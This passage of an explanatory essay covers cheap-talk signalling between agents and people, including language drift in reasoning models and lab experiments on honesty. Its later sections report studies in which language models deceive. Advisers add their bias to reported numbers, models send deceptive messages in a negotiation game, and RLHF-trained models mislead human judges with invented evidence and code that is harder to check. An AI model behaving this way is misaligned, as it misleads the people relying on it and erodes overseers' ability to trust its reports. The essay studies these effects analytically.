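| Quasi-equivalence discovery | 0.93 | 0.93 |

We can reconstruct the 0.57. The lowest-energy code a pair can learn together assigns the lowest-energy move to the most common goal and the next four lowest-energy moves to the other four goals, in any order. Two agents from different pairs then always agree about the most common goal and agree about each of the others one time in four, which gives 0.44 + 0.56/4 = 0.58. The two methods in the bottom rows treat each group of moves that use the same energy as a single word. This gives them only five words from seventeen moves and uses more energy, but agents from different pairs can understand each other.

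Bullard and colleagues then removed the inequalities one at a time.

| Score with a stranger | Goals equally common | Goals unequally common |
|---|---|---|
| Free messages | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Messages with unequal costs | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Always naming the commonest goal | 0.20 | 0.44 |

With free messages, the algorithm did no better than guessing, even with information about how common each goal was. It scored 0.27, below the 0.44 from always guessing the most common goal, because the agents put some of their probability on other goals.

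Real agents may not keep their messages short unless their training makes them. Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, review experiments in which speakers used long messages even for common meanings, because long messages are easier to tell apart. Speakers gave frequent meanings short messages only after researchers penalised length and made listeners guess as early as possible. Many messages have the same length, so pressure to be brief would still leave many ties.

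### Learning a partner's code

Strangers who meet more than once can also learn from their mistakes, and it helps if one keeps the same code while the other adapts. If the sexton sticks to one code, Revere needs only one night to find out which it is. But if both men swap codes after every failure, they stay mismatched forever.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for this division of labour in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In their game, a human knows their current preference but an assistant doesn't. In each of T rounds, the human acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward between 0 and 1. The human's action may affect the reward directly, as when someone starts a job that the assistant then finishes. An action that doesn't affect the reward directly is cheap talk, with the human as speaker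 and the assistant as listener.

The measure of failure is regret,

α · (total reward of the best fixed pair of rules, chosen in hindsight) − (total reward actually earned),

with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The algorithms work as follows:

1. The human plans as if controlling both agents, choosing a rule for themselves and one for the assistant.
2. The human follows their own half of the plan and changes it rarely.
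3. The assistant runs a separate learner for each action the human might take. Each learner tries out responses and follows whichever has recently paid best.

Regret then grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall from the 63% target shrinks like 1/T^(1/4), so cutting it to a tenth can take 10,000 times as many rounds. A second version reduces regret to √T, so the same cut takes only 100 times as many rounds, but it assumes that the two share a code. Before the game, they agree on a random string of actions that means "new plan follows" and on a way to spell out the assistant's new rule. Nobody yet knows whether partners without a shared code could learn as fast.

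The 63% limit comes from having too few messages. With k messages, the assistant can use at most k different responses, so the pair has to find the k responses that together suit the most preferences. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false.

The assistant needs to know only its own options and the rewards it receives. The human must know the reward for every combination of actions, compute a plan for both sides, and keep to it long enough for the assistant to learn its part. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prescribe this behaviour for the human but don't test whether people behave that way.

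The sequence of preferences must also be fixed before play starts. If an adversary could choose each preference after studying the previous rounds, the shortfall would never shrink. With three preferences and two messages, some fixed code would have been right at least two thirds of the time in hindsight, but the adversary can always pick a preference that the partners communicate correctly at most half the time.

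### How far a common language helps

Language models already have some shared code when they first interact. They learn from human text, in which "blue" and "north" mean different things, so the words are not interchangeable. But further training can weaken these shared meanings if it rewards only success at a task.

Researchers noticed this language drift in small dialogue agents. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) trained agents on a translation game that passed text through an intermediate language and rewarded only the final result. A reward for fluent sentences reduced the drift somewhat but didn't preserve the meaning of the text. Combining this reward with a constraint on meaning worked better. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) repeatedly copied an agent, trained the copy on the task, and had the original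 imitate examples from the copy. This reduced drift and improved success at the task.

Large models now undergo a similar kind of training. They write out their reasoning and then an answer, and the reward often depends only on whether the answer is right. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a mild example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. They measure drift by

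average over prompts x of Σ P(w | x) · ln [ P(w | x) / π(w | x) ],

where the sum runs over every possible text w (reasoning plus answer), P is the probability that a human writer would produce it, and π is the model's probability. They prove that rewarding answers alone sets no upper limit on this quantity, while training a model to imitate fixed examples does.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that better performance may require giving up readable reasoning. The proof only weakly supports that conclusion, because a model that maximises its reward gives every answer but the best one a probability of zero, which makes the measure of drift infinite even if the reasoning remains in plain English. They accept that the drift in the theorem can come entirely from the answers, but still count it as drift. They also cite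 some practical evidence for a trade-off. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 penalised the model for mixing English and Chinese, which made its reasoning more readable but hurt performance.

Their experiment includes a kind of cross-play. They trained three small models on school mathematics, five times with rewards for right answers and five times by imitating worked solutions. Other models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and tried to predict the writer's answer. The last two columns compare how well they predicted the answers of the two kinds of writer, and a negative number means training on rewards made the reasoning harder to follow.

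| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training on rewards | Outside readers | Readers from other runs of the same training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 8% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 | 3% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 | 61% | 79% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Llama and Gemma had to learn the task almost from scratch, and separate runs of each model drifted apart despite starting from the same model and using the same data. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and its runs became easier for each other to read. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift comes from learning something new. This is reasonable but still a guess, because the evidence covers only three models and one set of problems, and Qwen may differ from the others in further ways.

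Language models can also form conventions without further training. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) randomly paired agents from a population of 24 copies of one model. Each agent chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points for matching its partner and losing 50 for a mismatch. The agents remembered their last five meetings, and the prompt never mentioned a wider group. For three of the four models tested, populations agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds, while the oldest model took longer. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

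With only Q and M to choose from, copies of Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time at first, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, but 56.3% of the time by the third meeting. After failing with M and then Q, an agent chose M next in 85% of cases, but after failing with Q and then M, it chose Q in only 45%. Populations therefore tended towards M, although no agent had shown a preference when tested alone. This hidden bias helps strangers in a way a little like the odd lever, because it makes separate populations of the same model more likely to settle on the same letter. However, the favourite letters varied from model to model.

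An established convention could be fragile. When Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter, the share of these agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2%, which is one agent in a population of 48, to 67%. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) studies the same kind of game in networks of agents. It uses choice probabilities extracted from four models instead of running the models live, which allows much larger populations. It counts a population as failing to agree if it hasn't reached agreement after 100,000 rounds.

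These games test whether agents can settle on a name, which is simpler than agreeing on a code for many states. Ashery and colleagues also built each population from copies of a single model, and they leave mixed populations, in which agents from different developers would start out favouring different names, to future work.

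## How people and language models talk when honesty costs them

Economists have tested cheap talk on people since the 1990s. In a typical experiment, one student sees a number and tells another student something about it. The listener earns most by choosing the same number, while the speaker earns most if the listener chooses a higher one. The students share a language and know the payoffs, so the experimenters can observe how they use words that already have a meaning.

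### People reveal more than equilibrium allows

Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) review these experiments in *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations*. When interests agree, people communicate well even without a ready-made language. In one experiment, groups of six speakers and six listeners could use only the symbols A and B to report which of two states held. Everyone could see how speakers had used the symbols in earlier rounds. Listeners took the right action 48% of the time in the first round, no better than chance. They were right 74% of the time by the tenth round and 95% by the twentieth.

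Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, studied communication between people whose interests conflict. The speaker saw one of five states (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and chose any set of these numbers. The listener saw one number drawn at random from that set and then picked an action from 1 to 9. The speaker could send a precise message by choosing a single number or an uninformative one by choosing all five.

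Speakers revealed less as their bias grew, as theory predicts. But their messages carried more information than the most informative equilibrium allows, and listeners relied on them more than it predicts, even when the bias was so large that babbling was the only equilibrium. In that case the most common message was "9", though many speakers sent messages that depended on the state.

The extra information did not raise average payoffs, which stayed close to the equilibrium level. Cai and Wang attribute this to truthful speakers often not being paired with trusting listeners.

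Listeners also made a systematic mistake. In any equilibrium with squared losses, the listener's actions must average to the action they would have taken without a message, because correct beliefs can't be too high on average. *A Laboratory Test of the No-Policy-Bias Implication of the Crawford-Sobel Game* reanalysed Cai and Wang's data and found that the average action departed from this level in every version of the experiment. Blume and colleagues describe a similar result from a market where sellers could make free claims about quality. Talk increased sales, but mainly because gullible buyers offered more than the goods were worth.

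Experience doesn't reliably make speakers less honest. In one game with no fully revealing equilibrium, speakers in the state where they gained most from being recognised were still getting their best payoff after 40 rounds. Speakers in another state had a reason to imitate them, but didn't do so often enough to make listeners stop believing the message. But in an experiment with two biased speakers, the speakers exaggerated more over time and communication broke down.

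A second speaker can help, though less reliably than theory predicts. Battaglini's scheme asks each adviser only about a matter on which that adviser is unbiased. Vespa and Wilson tested it with students, whose behaviour was close to full revelation when these matters corresponded to the horizontal and vertical axes of the problem. When the students had to rotate the axes to find them, full revelation disappeared and the speakers exaggerated.

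### Dislike of lying, or limited calculation

People may tell the truth so often because they dislike lying. In a 2005 experiment, Uri Gneezy found that people lied less when a lie would hurt the other person more. They also turned down gains that required a lie but accepted the same gains when no lie was necessary.

The other explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead. In theory, each correction by the listener invites a further exaggeration from the speaker. Cai and Wang suppose that most people stop partway:

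1. A level-0 speaker tells the truth, and a level-0 listener believes it.
2. A level-1 speaker expects belief, and exaggerates by the amount that would bring about the action they want.
3. A level-1 listener expects this exaggeration and corrects for it.
4. A level-2 speaker expects the correction and exaggerates further.

Cai and Wang could assign 75% of their subjects to one of these levels or to a sophisticated type that responded well to how people actually behaved. Most of the speakers they classified were at level 1 or 2. Everyone's reasoning starts from the literal meaning of the words, so the messages still carry some of that meaning. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found the same pattern among Taiwanese students in a game with five states, but behaviour was closer to equilibrium in a simpler version with three.

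Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, designed an experiment with 240 students to separate the two explanations. The speaker saw a colour, blue or green with equal probability, and could say "Blue", "Green" or "either Blue or Green". The listener then chose X, Y or Z. In the table, the speaker's payoff comes first.

| Listener's choice | Payoffs if the colour is blue | Payoffs if the colour is green |
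|---|---|---|
| X | 80, 80 | 30, 10 |
| Y | 10, 10 | 10, 80 |
| Z | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

A speaker who sees green gets 10 by revealing it, and would rather claim blue and get 30. The colour therefore stays hidden in equilibrium, and the listener always chooses Z and gets 50. In the experiment, listeners averaged 57.56. Speakers who saw blue said "Blue" 93% of the time. Speakers who saw green gave the vague but true answer 53% of the time and said "Blue" 43% of the time.

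A purely selfish speaker who expected to be believed would often do this too, even though it looks like partial honesty. If the colour is green and the listener believes every message, the speaker earns 30 by saying "Blue", 10 by saying "Green", and 50 by saying "either Blue or Green", which is true but vague and leads to Z.

Listeners failed to use much of the information in these messages. When they heard the vague answer, the colour was green 92% of the time, so choosing Y would have earned them about 74 on average, but they chose Z about half the time. A listener who knew the speakers' habits could have averaged about 65 over the whole game.

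To find out why people chose what they did, Lafky and colleagues had most participants play in teams of two. Each member wrote down what they expected the other side to do and explained their own suggestion, and the computer then carried out one member's choice. Most truthful speakers were also doing what they could expect to earn them the most. Players knew which rounds counted towards their opponents' pay, but this made no clear difference to how they communicated, which is evidence against generosity as the cause. Everyone also privately reported the lower of two dice rolls and earned more for a higher report, but honesty in that task was a poor predictor of honesty towards a listener.

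I find the evidence for limited reasoning stronger in this game, though it covers only two rounds without feedback. Dislike of lying may matter more elsewhere. Wang, Spezio and Camerer recorded speakers' eyes in a similar game and found that their pupils widened more when they told bigger lies. Guilt could cause this, but so could mental effort. Blume and colleagues review another experiment, whose estimates indicate that dislike of lying and limited reasoning both played a part, but that limited reasoning mattered more.

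### Language models as biased advisers

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the adviser in the Crawford-Sobel game. The prompt gave the state to six decimal places, the bias and the payoffs, and asked for one message with no explanation. They used five biases and three basic versions of the prompt. One was neutral, one told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one stressed accuracy and honesty. Including later extensions, they collected 39,569 messages.

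The listener was a program that estimated the state from each message, using other messages sent under the same conditions to learn the speaker's habits. The researchers sorted the states and the resulting actions into 20 equal ranges and calculated the mutual information between them. In the table, 1 means full revelation and 0 means babbling. The averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages.

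| Bias | Information from the models | Information in the best equilibrium | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 | 1.8 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 | 2.8 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 | 3.9 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 | 4.5 |

The models added their bias to the true state and sent the result instead of reporting a range. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their numbers were within 0.002 of the state plus 0.01. That figure combines all three versions of the prompt, so nearly all the models must have added the bias even when the prompt stressed honesty.

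People exaggerate in a similar way, by "simply adding an amount to the hidden state", according to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*. In Cai and Wang's terms, the models behaved like level-1 speakers, who send the message that would bring about exactly the action they want if the listener took the number literally. The program learned the offset and subtracted it, so the exaggeration didn't benefit the models.

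The researchers then told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. Four of the eight were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and these often stated one of the correct intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 64%. The other four models almost never did.

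A model could succeed at this by calculating the intervals or by recalling a textbook formula, so the researchers repeated the test with a hint that overstated the number of intervals by two, which makes an equilibrium impossible at every bias tested. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false hint and stated a correct interval in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2% of its messages at any bias. GPT-5.5 mostly sent labels that fitted the false number, such as "Interval 9", so its good results with the correct hint are weaker evidence that it understood the equilibrium.

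The correct hint also made the speakers worse off in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Reporting intervals to a listener that has already learned the speaker's habits only adds the listener's error to the speaker's loss, so the models had nothing to gain from being vague. As Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment can't show what the models would do in a game where vagueness helped the speaker.

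### When the measuring program misreads the code

The first analysis of the hinted messages gave nearly the opposite result. The listening program took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line from those numbers to the states. This worked when every message was a bare number like "0.5921". But a model given the hint might send "Interval 7" one time and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" another. The program treated these as 7 and 0.51 on the same scale.

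With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the seven equilibrium intervals to six decimal places in 80% of its messages. The program found only two intervals in the messages and gave them an information score of 0.170. The researchers then gave the program a separate rule for each kind of message, using the midpoint when the message named a range. With these rules, the same messages scored 0.540, slightly above the equilibrium value of 0.529, and the program found six intervals. The seventh is so narrow that very few of the 200 test states fell into it.

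An alternative program made a different mistake and classified near-full revelation as near-babbling. It converted each message into a list of numbers that represented the meaning of its words, which preserved too little of the value of a string such as "0.0592". The procedure for counting intervals also penalised extra intervals so heavily that it would have counted only two for a perfect seven-interval speaker.

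These mistakes resemble the sexton and Revere using different codes. A low score can mean that the speaker conveyed little, or that the listener used for the measurement couldn't decode the message. The program's calculations were consistent, so they couldn't show which had happened. The researchers found the problem by reading the messages. They then added a check that doesn't use a fitted listener. It extracts the interval from the text and compares it with the correct interval and the true state. This check wouldn't work for agents that invented their own symbols.

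### Is "state plus bias" honest?

Suppose the best share is 0.5, the bias is 0.12, and the adviser says "0.62". The message is a lie under Sobel's definition if it means "the best share is 0.62", but an accurate statement of what the adviser wants if it means "I would like you to invest 0.62". The number alone could mean either, though a saver who asked about the fund would naturally expect the first meaning.

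The message deceives a saver who takes the number literally, because they become certain of a false value when "0.5" would have given them the true one. It doesn't deceive a saver who knows the habit, since they subtract 0.12 and learn the exact truth.

Even the trusting saver gains from listening. They lose at most 0.12², or 0.0144, compared with 0.083 if they ignore the adviser and 0.035 in the best equilibrium. The false message misleads them but still helps them by their own goals. It stops helping if the bias, b, is large enough. Above about 0.29, b² exceeds the loss from ignoring the adviser, although the limit of 1 on investments would reduce the loss for high states.

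The models' intentions are harder to judge. They may have been trying to mislead a trusting listener, or merely combining the numbers in the prompt. An experiment could test this by telling a model that the listener always subtracts the bias and checking whether the model then adds the bias twice. A speaker that wants the higher action would have a reason to do that, unlike one that only wants to be understood.

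### Messages before each round of a game

When language models exchange messages about their plans, they may respond to what the messages mean or merely to the extra text in the prompt. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tried to separate these effects. They had 19,200 pairs of small models each play ten rounds of one of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Half of the pairs exchanged one-sentence messages before each round. The experiment used four models and six descriptions of the situation.

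Language models changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and description, and less steady in five. With messages, the models also chose the cooperative pair of actions more often and earned more.

Much of the average effect comes from how two models, Qwen and Granite, behaved without messages. They changed their action more than 90% of the time, and in most runs they switched every round. They did this even in a game where one action was better whatever the partner did. Messages reduced how often they switched by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, compared with only 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon.

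*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, found that average cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was smoother when models could talk. But an average can stay the same while individual models change their choices, as when half switch from A to B and the other half switch from B to A. Counting each model's own changes detects this switching.

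To test how a message's content affects switching, Lorè and colleagues replayed decisions from the games with messages, changing only the current message. They used the model's action probabilities to calculate the expected rate of switching. The table shows the reduction in this rate, in percentage points, compared with no message. Negative numbers mean more switching.

| Text shown before the decision | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
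|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The model's own message, presented as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Unrelated text, presented as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |
| Unrelated text, not presented as the partner's | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |

For Qwen, a real message reduced switching by 21 points more than unrelated text in the same format, so the content mattered. Qwen's own words reduced switching just as much when the prompt attributed them to the partner. Qwen was therefore responding to the kind of thing players say in these games, and the test gives no sign that it learned anything specific about its partner. Unrelated text reduced Falcon's switching about as much as a real message did. For Granite, the current message had almost no effect compared with silence, so the large effect over whole games probably came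 from earlier messages and the history they produced.

How the models responded to a message also depended on the partner's last action. After the partner had played A, the cooperative action in most of these games, a self-interested message made Gemma switch 12 points more than a friendly one did. After the partner had played B, the self-interested message made Gemma switch 24 points less than the friendly one.

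Steady play doesn't require honest talk. A model that promised every round to cooperate, but never did, would count as perfectly steady. To study honesty, researchers need to compare what players say with what they intend or do.

### Deals that nobody enforces

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, compared people and language models in a four-player game of conquest based on the board game *Risk*. Each player has a secret objective, sees only part of the map, and can negotiate privately with one opponent per turn. Players can promise to send troops or not to attack, but nothing enforces a promise. Forty people played 82 games against language models, and other games had only models as players.

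The researchers identified deceptive messages by comparing what a model told its opponent with its private written reasoning. A mixed group of six models sent a deceptive message in 20.2% of negotiations, and the strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 31.2%. The study has no comparable figure for people because they didn't write down their reasoning.

A player can keep every promise and still mislead an ally about its objective. Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived more often than the mixed group, but it kept 77.7% of its agreements, compared with 70.2% for the group and 65.4% for people. The difference from people was statistically significant for Gemini but not for the group.

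The researchers then changed the instructions for one of the four players:

| Instruction to one player | Share of games won |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation allowed | 12.3% |
| Bargain more aggressively | 30.9% |
| Ask for more support | 30.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

Under the last instruction, the share of negotiations with deceptive messages rose from 21.1% to 83.0%, while the share of agreements kept fell only from 70.6% to 62.2%. Deception was clearly profitable against these opponents, but hard bargaining was almost as profitable. The ordinary models were easy to bargain with, closing a deal in about 94% of negotiations and accepting more than two thirds of those deals without a counteroffer. An opponent that checked past promises or demanded better terms might have made both tactics less profitable.

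### Speakers trained on approval

In all of these experiments, the models read about their payoffs in a prompt and did not learn from the results. Models do learn from people's judgements in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare or rate answers and training makes the answers they approve of more likely. The model is then a speaker whose reward depends on what the listener believes about its answer.

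A small table shows the difficulty. Suppose an answer is either right or wrong, and the speaker earns 1 if the listener accepts it.

| The answer is | Listener accepts it | Listener rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0 |

The speaker wants the listener to believe "this answer is correct" in both rows, just as Sally wanted the demanding job whatever her ability, so the message isn't self-signalling. If admitting doubt leads to rejection, it earns 0, so the speaker gains nothing by it.

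Imperfect checking reduces the reward for wrong answers but may not remove it. If the listener catches one wrong answer in four, a confident wrong answer still earns 3/4 on average. With a penalty k for each error caught, it earns 3/4 − k/4, so admitting doubt, which earns nothing, is at least as good once k reaches 3. The helpful speaker that Kirchner and colleagues trained earned nothing for a wrong answer, so it did not gain from undetected errors.

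In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used a standard form of training on approval to train models on questions about long texts and on programming problems. Human judges then had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. Training made the models better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The judges' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the questions and 18.3 on the programs. Although nobody had asked the models to mislead, some answers to the reading questions cited invented or selectively chosen evidence, and some faulty programs became harder to read and check.

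*Machine Bullshit*, a 2025 paper by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, looks at whether a model's claims follow its own beliefs. Its index is

1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between how likely the model considers a statement and whether it asserts the statement. A score near 1 means that what the model asserts has little to do with what it believes. Liang and colleagues found that RLHF made this kind of indifference to truth significantly worse. It also increased misleading talk that the index alone wouldn't identify, such as true statements chosen to give a false impression. Like mutual information, the index ignores direction, so a model that always asserted the opposite of what it believed would score 0, just like a perfectly sincere one.

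Batu El and James Zou added competition between speakers in *Moloch's Bargain*, also from 2025. Their models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, and learned from the audiences' preferences. In sales, a 6.3% increase in success came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation, and on social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more. These are relative increases, so the largest figure may partly reflect a low starting level. This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Because the audiences were simulated, the results show what this reward encourages but don't predict how real voters or customers would respond.

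### Why prompted models reveal and trained models mislead

The prompted advisers revealed nearly everything, while the models trained on approval became harder to judge. These findings are more compatible than they seem because the studies measured different things. If a speaker always adds its bias to the number it reports, a listener who has learned this habit gets nearly full information, but one who takes the number literally is misled. Hasani Balyani and colleagues measured what a listener who knew the habit could learn. Wen and colleagues measured the mistakes of people who had a few minutes to judge each answer and no record of how often similar answers had been wrong.

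The rewards also worked differently. In the Crawford-Sobel test, the prompt stated the payoff, and the models never found out what the listener did, so they couldn't learn from messages that brought a low payoff. Training on approval reinforces successful messages, so a model can learn ways of convincing a listener without being told about them. The advisers in the Crawford-Sobel test had already been through instruction tuning, which commonly includes training on human preferences. Such training evidently doesn't stop a model from revealing a number given in its prompt. In Wen and colleagues' tasks, the model often didn't know the right answer, and a persuasive wrong answer could receive a higher reward than an admission of doubt.

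Training can also make a listener's past experience misleading. Suppose a saver has learned to subtract 0.1 from every figure an adviser gives. If further training teaches the adviser to add 0.2, the saver who still subtracts 0.1 invests 0.1 too much, which is what an adviser with a bias of 0.1 wants. The saver can correct for the new habit only after comparing enough new messages with the truth, and by then another round of training may have changed the habit.
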